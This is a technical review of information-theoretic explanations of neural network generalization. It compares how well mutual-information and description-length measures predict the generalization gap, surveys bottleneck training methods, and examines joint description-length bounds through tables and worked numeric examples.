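The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.37 between I(X;T) and the generalization gap. It rose to 0.41 when I(X;T) was replaced with I(X;T|Y) and the information in the encoder's weights about the training set was added. The first measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the gap, and the second for about 17%. Holding a quantity nearly constant weakens its correlation with other quantities, so the 0.37 is weak evidence about networks that are free to vary their information.

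The improvement also depends on rescaling. The weight information alone had a correlation of 0.02 with the gap. Its plain sum with I(X;T|Y) had the same correlation because the weight estimates are much larger than those of I(X;T|Y). Kawaguchi and colleagues obtained 0.41 by scaling the weight information to have the same average as I(X;T|Y) before adding the two. Their theorem adds them without rescaling.

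The experiments used two estimators of I(X;T). The first, the sampling estimate, approximates the empirical mutual information. The second takes an average of logarithms where the first takes the logarithm of an average, which makes it larger. If the noise has the same variance σ² for every input, the second estimate equals the total variance of the layer's values divided by σ², in nats. For the earlier unit with activations 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1 and a noise variance of 0.1, it gives 3.6 bits, although four inputs cannot provide more than 2. The second estimate is therefore better understood as a measure of how far the representations spread compared with the noise.

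They repeated the experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST with 144 networks, without constraining the information. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. The Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, even if the relation is curved.

| Task | Sampling estimate (Spearman, Pearson) | Spread estimate (Spearman, Pearson) | Spread estimate plus rescaled weight information (Spearman, Pearson) |
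|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 0.18, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.41 |
| MNIST | 0.27, −0.13 | 0.79, 0.55 | 0.83, 0.62 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.03, −0.21 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.64 |

On the two image tasks, the estimate closest to the actual mutual information predicts the generalization gap poorly, and its correlation with the gap has the wrong sign in three of four cases. The spread estimate does much better. On the task with points in a plane, the sampling estimate had a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with the gap when it used 500 points drawn from the known distribution, but −0.10 when it used only the 50 training points.

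### The layer, the noise and the coefficient

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and choice of 15,000 training images. These networks are deterministic, so they had to assume some noise in each of the five layers they examined. They set the noise in two ways. In the first, they chose the variance that made the layer's activations most likely, while requiring the estimated information to fall from layer to layer. In the second, they scaled the noise to the largest activation in the layer. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss, using the spread estimate.

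| Quantity | Most likely noise (Spearman, Pearson) | Activation-scaled noise (Spearman, Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), input layer | 0.68, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.01 |
| I(X;T), last hidden layer | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.51 |
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.71 |
| I(X;T), smallest over layers | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.85 |
| I(X;T\|Y) plus encoder information, average over layers | 0.44, 0.28 | 0.49, 0.29 |
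| I(X;T\|Y) plus encoder information, smallest over layers | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.82 |

With the most likely noise, the layer average of I(X;T) and the smallest combined sum have almost the same Spearman correlation, 0.85 and 0.86, but their Pearson correlations are 0.21 and 0.85. How much adding the encoder information appears to help therefore depends on which correlation is reported. Much of the Pearson increase comes from taking the smallest value across layers instead of the average, which alone raises the correlation of I(X;T) from 0.21 to 0.72. With activation-scaled noise, the smallest I(X;T) has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 by itself, and adding the encoder information lowers it slightly.

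The first noise rule, which uses the most likely noise, has a problem at the input layer. There T is the image itself, so training cannot change its mutual information with the input. With activation-scaled noise, the correlation with the gap is about zero, as expected, but with the most likely noise the Spearman correlation is 0.68. This correlation must come from the choice of noise. The rule sets the noise from the deepest layer backwards and forces each layer to have at least as much estimated information as the next, so the noise assigned to the input depends on the later layers. The input layer also makes up more than half of the layer average in the one network for which Kawaguchi and colleagues list the values.

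Training error predicted the gap about as well as any of these quantities. Its Pearson correlation was −0.85 with the gap in loss and −0.88 with the gap in error rate, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best combined measure. The correlations with training error are negative because networks that fitted the training data better had larger gaps. Training accuracy ranged from 54% to 100%, so many networks had small gaps because they had not learned much. The gap in error rate had a correlation of −0.61 with test error, so choosing the network with the smallest gap would tend to select one that does worse on new images.

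### Binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger used binary networks to avoid the choice of noise, and they analysed mostly layers of ten or fewer units. For each architecture and dataset, they calculated the Spearman correlation between I(X;T) and validation accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. Networks with the same architecture and dataset differed in their random starting weights and usually in weight decay. A positive correlation means that networks with higher I(X;T), and so less compression, were more accurate. The synthetic task is the 12-bit one from the 2017 study by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. Multiple values in a cell are for successive layers.

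| Architecture | Synthetic task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.55 | | | |
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 units | | −0.08*, 0.38 | 0.57, 0.77 | |
| Convolutional (LeNet5) | | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with two narrower layers | | | | −0.26* |
| LeNet5 with varying layer widths | | | | 0.49 |
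| Bottleneck (a narrow layer before the last hidden layer) | | 0.68 | 0.86 | |
| Hourglass (layers narrow, then widen) | | 0.78 | 0.60 | |

Results marked \* are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The first two values for the synthetic task come from layers too wide for a reliable estimate.

Of the 19 correlations, 12 are significantly positive and four are significantly negative. The sign changes with the architecture even on a single dataset. On MNIST, the correlation is −0.76 for one stack of fully connected layers and 0.78 for the hourglass architecture.

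Some of the positive values arise because the narrowest layer was too small to tell the classes apart. In the bottleneck and hourglass networks, Nothnagel and Geiger varied the width of this layer from 2 to 10 units. Two binary units have only four possible patterns, so the layers after them can have at most 2 bits of information about the input, but telling ten equally common classes apart takes 3.3 bits. Such a network cannot exceed 40% accuracy. Its low mutual information reflects lost information about the labels, and losing more can only lower accuracy.

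The strongest negative value came from the 1,024-unit network on MNIST, where I(X;T) rose and accuracy fell as weight decay grew. This is surprising, since stronger regularisation should reduce the information, and Nothnagel and Geiger leave it to future work. In the small network on FashionMNIST, information and accuracy both rose with weight decay up to a threshold, then fell.

They explain the inconsistent pattern by noting that a representation can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail, which reduces I(X;T|Y), or by becoming less informative about the task, which reduces I(Y;T). On a ten-class task, a drop in I(X;T) from 6 bits to 4 may be harmless, while a drop from 3.3 bits to 2 must lower accuracy. They measure validation accuracy, so the experiment tests whether compressed networks do better on new data, which is a broader question than whether those networks have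 a smaller generalization gap.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies language models using both kinds of information instead of I(X;T) alone. It treats pre-training as lossy compression, in which a model retains only the information in its training data that helps it predict the next part of a text. Across families of open-weight models, how close a model came to the best possible trade-off between compression and prediction could be used to predict its scores on a wide range of benchmarks. A model can be close to this optimum while keeping a lot of information, so the result does not show that a low I(X;T) is better in itself. Benchmark scores also measure performance rather than overfitting.

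### Information, clusters and a possible common cause

Adilova and colleagues included the gap itself, along with accuracy and the tightness of the class clusters. Half of their eight setups used a conditional entropy bottleneck, whose training objective is

I(X;T|Y) + β × (classification loss).

Here a larger β means less compression, the reverse of the more common convention. The experiments used seven values of β between 2 and 1,000, with five random seeds for each, on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because the experiments varied β directly, their results are evidence of what compression does, which the studies above could not provide.

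Stronger compression (smaller β) reduced accuracy. The rank correlation between β and accuracy was 0.90 on the training data and 0.88 on the test data. Networks with more information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.74 on the test data. They also had a somewhat larger generalization gap (a correlation of about 0.3), which agrees with the theory. But the smallest values of β led to underfitting, which accounts for part of the reduction in the gap.

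In the other four setups, which used continuous dropout, Adilova and colleagues varied a penalty that either tightened or loosened the class clusters. In their per-seed analysis, the correlation between mutual information and the generalization gap was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds. The correlation between clustering and the gap was 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

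The relation between information and cluster spread was negative for underfitted dropout networks and positive for normally trained and overfitted ones. Adilova and colleagues therefore conjecture that generalisation is a common cause of both quantities.

This conjecture needs rewording to be testable. How well a network generalises is itself a result of training, so it is an odd candidate for a cause of the network's representations. A setting such as the regularisation strength is a more natural common cause, since it can change the mutual information, the clusters and the generalisation gap together. The choice of networks may also contribute to the correlation, because selecting networks by their outcome can create correlations that are absent from the full set. To get enough variation, Adilova and colleagues included slightly underfitted and slightly overfitted networks and discarded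 those with low training accuracy. They leave a causal analysis to future work.

### Penalising the information during training

The usual way to penalise I(X;T) is the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues published in 2017. For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and the network draws T from it. The training loss is the classification loss plus β times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between this Gaussian and a fixed reference distribution, which is an upper bound on I(X;T). A conditional entropy bottleneck instead uses a separate reference distribution for each class. *Text embedding models can be great data engineers* (2025) credits the original method with making models more robust on MNIST and ImageNet.

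Penalising I(X;T) during training can make it useless as a predictor of overfitting. In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small deterministic networks on points in a plane, some with a bottleneck penalty, and estimated I(X;T) by dividing each activation into ten bins. Without the penalty, the Spearman correlation between I(X;T) and the generalisation gap was 0.33. With the penalty, which pushed those networks towards low information, the correlation was −0.04, and adding the weight information raised it to at most 0.08.

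Recent applied papers report that a moderate penalty helps and a strong one hurts. *VIB-AVSR* (2026) adds variational bottlenecks to a speech recogniser that passes both sound and video to a language model. With background voices as noise, a single bottleneck worked best at the output of the audio encoder, where the average word error rate was 15.03%. Adding a third bottleneck made the results worse in every condition, including clean speech. When the penalty coefficient β was 1, the average error rate rose to 17.68%.

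*IBNorm* (2025) builds the compression into a normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales activations. It compared compression strengths of 0.5, 4 and 8, and 4 gave the best scores. These experiments measure robustness and overall performance, and do not show whether the gap between training and test performance became smaller.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. The models it studies first predict attributes a person can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from these attributes alone. Such models often encode extra information about the image in the attribute values. Galliamov and colleagues penalised the mutual information between the image and the attributes, using two versions of the penalty. The table gives class accuracy, averaged over five runs,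 for four of the models. CUB contains photographs of birds, AwA2 photographs of animals, and aPY photographs of animals and objects.

| Dataset | Model | No penalty | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Hard attributes, trained separately | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| CUB | Soft attributes, trained jointly | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| CUB | Attributes predicted in sequence | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
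| AwA2 | Hard attributes, trained separately | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| AwA2 | Soft attributes, trained jointly | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| AwA2 | Attributes predicted in sequence | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| aPY | Soft attributes, trained jointly | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| aPY | Soft attributes, trained separately | 79.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% |

The penalty improved all seven models tested on CUB, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The aPY models gained 5 to 6 points. On AwA2 the results were mixed, with most changes below one point, which does not support the paper's statement that the penalised models consistently outperform the others.

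Only the second version of the penalty includes an explicit estimate of the information between image and attributes. In the first, the derivation turns the information terms into ordinary prediction losses, and β remains only as a factor of 1 − β on the attribute term. The first version might therefore work by changing the balance between predicting attributes and predicting classes. On CUB the two versions were never more than 0.7 points apart, so the gain did not require an explicit information term.

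### Fewer bits, or noise and smoothness

The formula for the variational penalty illustrates Amjad and Geiger's argument that bottleneck training works at least partly through added noise and tight class clusters. If the encoder gives one coordinate of T the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, the penalty in nats is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

Suppose an encoder places two equally common classes at μ = 2 and μ = −2, with σ = 0.1. The penalty is 5.5 bits, although T has only 1 bit of information about the input, namely the class. Moving the classes to 1 and −1 and raising σ to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 1.2 bits, but the actual information falls only to about 0.9 bits. Almost all of the reduction in the penalty therefore comes from the smaller scale and added noise.

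Noise of this kind makes the decoder smoother. Consider a decoder that predicts a number by multiplying T by a weight w, and a squared loss. If training adds independent noise of variance σ² to T, the expected loss for an example with target y is

(wT − y)² + σ²w².

The second term penalises a large w, as weight decay does, and does not depend on how many inputs can be distinguished using T. The network could avoid this penalty by making T 100 times larger and w 100 times smaller, but the μ² term in the variational penalty prevents this by penalising a large T. Together, the two terms limit how sharply the prediction can change with T. If one switches off the noise after training, the encoder becomes deterministic and its mutual information can return to its maximum, but w stays small.

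Westphal and colleagues connect this smoothness to generalisation. They measure how much information the network's output contains about noise that is independent of the input. A high value means that small disturbances change the output a lot, which implies a large Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. Known generalisation bounds grow with this constant. From smoothness alone, one would therefore expect less overfitting after adding a noisy bottleneck.

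Experiments that remove the noise also cannot settle whether low mutual information goes with less overfitting. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that noise in its bottleneck consistently mattered on two of its datasets. The noise made the encoder random, but it also brought the distribution of T closer to a Gaussian, which another part of the method requires. Removing it changes both the mutual information and the shape of the distribution, so the effect cannot be attributed to mutual information alone.

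An experiment that separates the explanations would have to change the number of bits while keeping the noise and the scale of T fixed. Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments with binary networks come closest, because the hidden units have no noise and cannot change scale, so a layer can lose information only by mapping different inputs to the same activation pattern. Less information went with higher accuracy in some architectures and lower accuracy in others.

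## Bounds from the joint description length of representations

I(X;T) measures how much T reveals about a single input. Overfitting, however, is a difference in performance between examples used in training and examples that were not, and a quantity computed input by input can miss it. Sefidgaran and colleagues (2023) replaced I(X;T) with the number of bits needed to describe the representations of a whole training set and an equally large test set together. The test set is used only in the proof, not in training.

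### One short message for all the predictions

The approach builds on a game that Avrim Blum and John Langford described in 2003, which Sefidgaran and colleagues recount. Alice has n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. Bob has the same 2n inputs in an agreed order, but he has no labels and doesn't know which inputs belong to the training set. Alice sends Bob a message from which he works out a label for every input. If a message of b bits reproduces all the training labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of wrong labels on the test inputs is at most

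(b + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

To see why, suppose a message produces k wrong labels. The split into training and test examples is random, so the chance that all k errors land in the test half is at most 2^−k. The chance that this happens for any of the 2^b possible messages is therefore at most 2^(b−k), which is below δ once k exceeds b + log₂(1/δ).

A threshold classifier's predictions can be sent in a very short message. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 above ½, and the classifier predicts 1 for every input above a threshold that it learns from 50,000 examples. If Bob sorts all 100,000 inputs, the predictions are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. There are 100,001 such sequences, so 17 bits are enough to identify the right one. If the classifier makes no training errors, its test error is at most 0.0004 with 95% confidence.

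### Priors that stay the same when examples swap places

To allow for training errors and random algorithms, Sefidgaran and colleagues replace the message with a probability distribution Q over the 2n predictions, called the prior. A code built for Q takes ln(1/q) nats to describe a sequence of probability q. The description length R is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of the predictions and Q. Their first theorem is

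expected gap ≤ √(2R/n).

The prior Q must be symmetric. Each training example is paired with a test example, and swapping the inputs, labels and predictions of the two members of any pair must not change the probability under Q. Q may depend on the inputs and labels, but not on which member of a pair was in the training set.

The proof has two steps:

1. A standard inequality (the Donsker–Varadhan lemma) replaces the actual distribution of the predictions with Q, at a cost of R. For every positive λ, λ times the expected gap is at most R plus the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × gap) under Q.
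2. Under Q, each pair is equally likely to be in either order, so it adds +1/n or −1/n to the gap with equal probability, or nothing. The logarithm is therefore at most λ²/2n. Choosing the best λ gives √(2R/n).

For the threshold classifier, Q can give equal probability to every sequence that some threshold produces. Sefidgaran and colleagues bound the number of sequences using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For dimension d there are at most (2en/d)^d sequences. Thresholds have d = 1, so R is at most ln(2en), or 12.5 nats for n = 50,000, and the bound is 0.022. The exact count of 100,001 sequences gives 11.5 nats. The bound holds for any labels. If the labels are coin flips, the threshold that fits the training set best has an expected gap of about 0.004.

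Another symmetric prior treats all 2n predictions as independent draws from one distribution. The description length is then a sum with one term per input, and the terms for the n training inputs add up to n times the empirical mutual information between input and prediction. With balanced classes, each prediction takes 1 bit to describe, even though the threshold determines all of them.

| Prior for the threshold classifier | R for n = 50,000 | Bound for n = 50,000 | Bound for n = 5,000,000 |
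|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, over whole sequences | 12.5 nats | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Separate, one input at a time | 69,000 nats | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The separate count grows in proportion to n, so its bound never shrinks, even for a classifier with a single parameter.

### From predictions to representations

A description length for predictions is a poor training objective, because a network can minimise it by giving every input the same answer. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore apply the idea to T, so that the encoder controls the gap and the decoder is free to fit the labels. Let D be the description length, in nats, of the representations of all 2n examples. For C classes, their main theorem is

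expected gap ≤ 2 √[(2D + C + 2) / n].

The pairing argument has to change here because the encoder and decoder are trained on the same examples, so swapping a training example with a test example would change the training set and therefore the decoder. The proof instead swaps only the representations of examples with the same label, leaving the inputs and labels in place. The prior must be unchanged by every such swap. The term C + 2 allows for classes that occur more often in one half than in the other.

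The theorem covers any decoder. The prior and the proof treat the decoder as already trained. D measures how far the real representations are from a distribution in which the two halves of each class are interchangeable. If they are interchangeable, no decoder can do better on the training half than on the test half, except through differences in class counts.

With 50,000 examples and ten classes, the bound is below 1 only if D is less than about 6,200 nats (9,000 bits), an average of 0.09 bits for each of the 100,000 representations. For the bound to limit the gap to 0.1, D must be below 57 nats in total.

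### A faster rate when training errors are rare

In their 2025 follow-up, Sefidgaran and colleagues proved a bound in which the gap can shrink in proportion to D/n instead of its square root. Let a be the test error, b the training error and h₂ the entropy of a biased coin. They define

h_D(a, b) = 2h₂((a + b)/2) − h₂(a) − h₂(b),

and show that the expected value of h_D is at most (D + log₂ n)/n plus a term for unequal class counts. The function uses logarithms to base 2, so D must be in bits. When b = 0, h_D is at least a, which gives the linear rate, as in the game with Alice and Bob. In general h_D is at least (a − b)², which gives back the square root.

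Suppose 500 bits describe all 100,000 representations in a ten-class problem and the training error is zero. The 2023 bound is 0.24 and the 2025 bound is about 0.04. The description length accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.04, and the rest comes from the term for unequal class counts. Sefidgaran and colleagues call this term negligible based on a calculation with a training error of 0.05, but it matters more when the training error is zero. They also omit the older bound's leading factor of 2 when comparing the two bounds, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is.

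### What the symmetric prior charges for

The next table gives both bounds for two-class networks with n = 50,000. The description lengths are the smallest possible under a symmetric prior, apart from a few bits for counts.

| What T contains | D in bits | 2023 bound | 2025 bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label of every example | 0 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The stored training label, or 0 for any other input, with coin-flip labels | 50,000 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
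| The answer of a threshold fixed before training, with 10% of labels flipped at random | 46,900 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A different value for every example | 1,400,000 | 12.5 | Vacuous | Depends on the decoder |

The input compression bound gives a gap of 0.0075 for the label-storing encoder, but this encoder has a large description length. Among the 50,000 or so examples with label 1, T is 1 for those in the training set and 0 for the rest. A symmetric prior must give the same probability to every way of choosing which half gets the 1s, so encoding the choice takes one bit per example.

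The fixed threshold does not depend on the data and so cannot overfit, yet its description length is almost as large. T differs from the label for a tenth of the inputs in each class. The threshold and the input determine T exactly, but the symmetric prior cannot use this because it must ignore which input in a class belongs to which representation. The bound for predictions allows swaps only of whole examples, so its prior can use the threshold, and the bound is 0 here. D therefore also counts disagreement between the representation and the label, however simple the encoder is, although Sefidgaran and colleagues present it as a measure of the encoder's structure and simplicity.

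In the last row, T has a different value for each example, as in a network that keeps its whole input. The prior must spread its probability over every ordering of 50,000 representations within each class, so both bounds are vacuous, and a useful bound for such networks requires a further step.

### Rounding the representations of a deterministic encoder

For a deterministic encoder with continuous values, the description length is infinite. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore use the description length of a simplified encoder's representations. If the simplified network's expected gap is at most ε smaller than the real network's, the theorem holds with this description length and an extra ε on the right-hand side. The real network's decoder still receives the exact representations, unlike in a network with noise added to T.

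In one example, X lies between 0 and 1, and T is −1 + X/5 for X below 0.5 and 1 + X/5 above it. I(X;T) is infinite, but the values of T lie in two narrow clusters. Rounding each value to the centre of its cluster changes it by less than 0.05 on average and leaves 1 bit of information about the input. If the label is the cluster and the decoder uses only the sign of T, the rounding changes no prediction. Then ε and D are both 0, and the bound for 50,000 examples is 0.018. The theorem therefore accounts for geometric compression, which I(X;T) does not reflect.

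Rounding needs a separate argument that ε is small. A constant encoder always has D = 0, but its gap is close to zero, so ε is about as large as the gap one wants to bound. One workable argument is that the loss changes slowly with T, a condition that Kawaguchi and colleagues also need for their binning result. Sefidgaran and colleagues point out that rounding would also make the earlier mutual information bounds finite, so the joint count, rather than finiteness, distinguishes their bound.

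### Learning the prior during training

The variational bottleneck uses one standard Gaussian as the prior for all classes. The theorem allows priors that depend on the labels, so in their 2023 experiments Sefidgaran and colleagues gave each class five Gaussians of its own. After each training step, they moved the nearest Gaussian of the correct class slightly towards each representation. A lossy version applied the penalty to noisy copies of the representations while the decoder received the originals. They trained a small convolutional encoder with a linear decoder on CIFAR-10. The best test accuracy was 62.5% with the variational bottleneck, 64% with the class-dependent priors and 65% with the lossy version.

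The 2025 paper uses a mixture of 20 Gaussians for each class. The objective leads to a mixture because the distribution closest on average to a set of Gaussians is their mixture. Each step divides every training image's weight among the Gaussians of its class according to how close each one is, then moves the Gaussians towards the weighted average of their images. In the lossy version, the weights have nearly the same formula as attention weights in transformers. The table gives test accuracies averaged over five runs.

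| Encoder | Dataset | No penalty | Variational bottleneck | Class-dependent priors (2023) | Gaussian mixtures (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Small convolutional | USPS (handwritten digits) | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Small convolutional | INTEL (landscapes) | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
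| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The mixtures had the highest test accuracy in all five settings, beating the variational bottleneck by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. The ResNet18 encoders had already been trained on ImageNet with other forms of regularisation, which leaves less room for a new penalty to help. Each penalised figure is the best test accuracy over a range of penalty strengths, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether networks with a smaller description length have a smaller generalisation gap.

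The theory only partly covers the method, because the penalty includes only the training half of the description length (the test half is unavailable) and a prior fitted to the training representations is not exactly symmetric. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove two extensions for nearly symmetric priors and describe the effect on the bound as small. One extension allows the symmetry to fail with some probability, but adds a term that stays small only if this probability is below about e^(−2n). With 50,000 examples and a failure probability of one in a million, the extra term is about 2, the largest value h_D can take.

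The other extension requires that replacing one training example change the probability of any resulting prior by a factor of at most e^s, which is known as differential privacy. The extra term is then about s²/2, or 0.005 for s = 0.1. The condition must hold for the whole training run, because the representations that shape the prior depend on the trained encoder. The 2025 paper does not measure s for its method and leaves the exact deviation from symmetry to future work.

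### Information in the outputs and distances between distributions

With the best symmetric prior, R in the theorem for predictions equals the mutual information, given the labels, between the predictions and the n coin flips that decide which member of each pair goes into the training set. Sefidgaran and colleagues identify it as a slightly tighter form of the functional conditional mutual information, which Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2021. That quantity measures how well an observer could tell from a network's outputs which examples it trained on.

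For the label-storing network, an observer who knows the method can identify the training example in every pair unless both labels are 0. The outputs therefore carry 37,500 bits about the 50,000 coin flips, and the bound is 1.02. This is vacuous but smaller than the 2023 bound of 2.4 for representations. Unlike I(S;W), the information in the outputs does not include information in the weights that never affects an output, so copying the training set into unused weights leaves it at zero.

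Lyu and colleagues apply this idea to representations in their recognizable information bottleneck. A second network, the critic, is trained to distinguish representations of training examples from those of unseen examples, and the training objective penalises the encoder when the critic succeeds. Unlike the variational bottleneck, this method needs a set of unseen examples.

Haiyun He, Christina Lee Yu and Ziv Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap through the distance between the distributions of representations on training and test data. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and gets smaller in deeper layers. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other, and is smallest at some layer, not necessarily the last. For the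 label-storing encoder, the pair (T, Y) is (1, 1) for half of the training examples but almost never for new ones, so the two distributions are far apart even though T has a single bit. These bounds compare distributions for a given trained network, while D measures the description length of 2n particular representations. An encoder that keeps all the detail of its input therefore need not have a large distance between the two distributions.

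### Compression of the weights

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang et al., 2026) concludes that it does for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, if compression means a short description of the weights. The paper measures this description length with a game like that of Alice and Bob. The two share the inputs, the architecture and the training procedure, and Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the network on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. The resulting measure, the prequential regret, is the total length of this code minus the final network's loss on the whole training set.

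After the last block, Bob can train the final network himself, so the labels must have carried the information about its weights. Yang and colleagues formalize this by proving that the expected regret is at least the mutual information between the weights and the training labels, given the inputs. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as anyone could assign them from the inputs and the weights. They cannot check this assumption for real networks, so they test the regret empirically instead.

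The theorem has little content when the image determines the label, as in most image classification, because the mutual information is then zero for every network, whether or not it overfits. The assumption also requires a training loss of exactly zero, in which case the regret measures only how badly the partly trained networks predict the next block.

The paper connects its measure to representations by splitting the information in two. The information that training representations carry about the training inputs is at most

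I(inputs; representations | encoder) + I(inputs; encoder).

The second term, which corrects for the encoder being learned, is never larger than the description length of the weights. A short description does not limit the first term, because an encoder that copies its input has no weights to describe but retains all the information in that input.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, using the settings of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The Pearson correlation between the regret and the gap was 0.92 for both the loss and the error rate. The corresponding correlations were 0.25 and 0.08 for an estimate of I(S;W) from the earlier study, and 0.84 and 0.72 for the smallest sum of representation and encoder information. On CIFAR-100, the correlations over 99 networks were also above 0.9. The CIFAR-10 correlations cover only networks with a training accuracy above 85%. The earlier study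 included networks with training accuracy as low as 54%, so the two sets of correlations may not cover the same networks.

The correlation is high partly because of how the regret is calculated. Each network is tested on a block of examples that it has not yet seen. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the last block contains about 1,800 of the 15,000 images, and the network that encodes it has trained on the other 13,200. The regret per example is thus an average of losses on unseen data minus the final training loss, which is close to the definition of the gap. The regret is useful for estimating the gap without setting data aside, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that compression causes good generalisation.

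The paper also derives two bounds on the test error, and both are vacuous for every network. Their prior has to describe the weights and which of the training and test examples formed the training set. With 50,000 examples of each, describing the split takes about 99,990 bits. A message that long can always specify a split in which every test label is wrong, so the first bound never falls below an error rate of 1. The second bound, for random training algorithms, includes the same description length and is vacuous for the same reason.

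### Computing the bounds for a trained network

The 2023 and 2025 papers on joint description length report accuracies but not the value of the bound for any trained network. Calculating it requires representations of unseen examples, an exactly symmetric prior and, for a deterministic network, a rounding with a proven ε. The divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture has no simple formula, so Sefidgaran and colleagues average an upper and a lower estimate of it, which does not guarantee an upper bound. Anyone with labels for the unseen examples can also measure the generalization gap directly. The bounds are therefore more useful as explanations, or as a source of penalties for training, than as a replacement for a test set.

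The other quantities also take a lot of computation to estimate. Estimating the information in the outputs requires repeated training on different halves of a double-sized sample. The prequential regret requires training on up to 40 increasingly large portions of the data, which took 6 to 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each CIFAR-10 network and 8 to 16 hours for each CIFAR-100 network. Yang and colleagues leave transformers and language models to future work.

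A favourable case indicates how tight the joint bound could be. Suppose a ten-class network has collapsed completely, so that T is just the predicted class, and that it misclassifies none of its 50,000 training images and 5% of new ones. Under a symmetric prior, locating the 2,500 errors among 100,000 examples takes about 16,900 bits, and naming the wrong classes takes another 7,900. The 2023 bound is 1.66, and the 2025 bound is about 0.46, nine times the actual gap of 0.05. Any further detail in T that survives the rounding makes both bounds larger.
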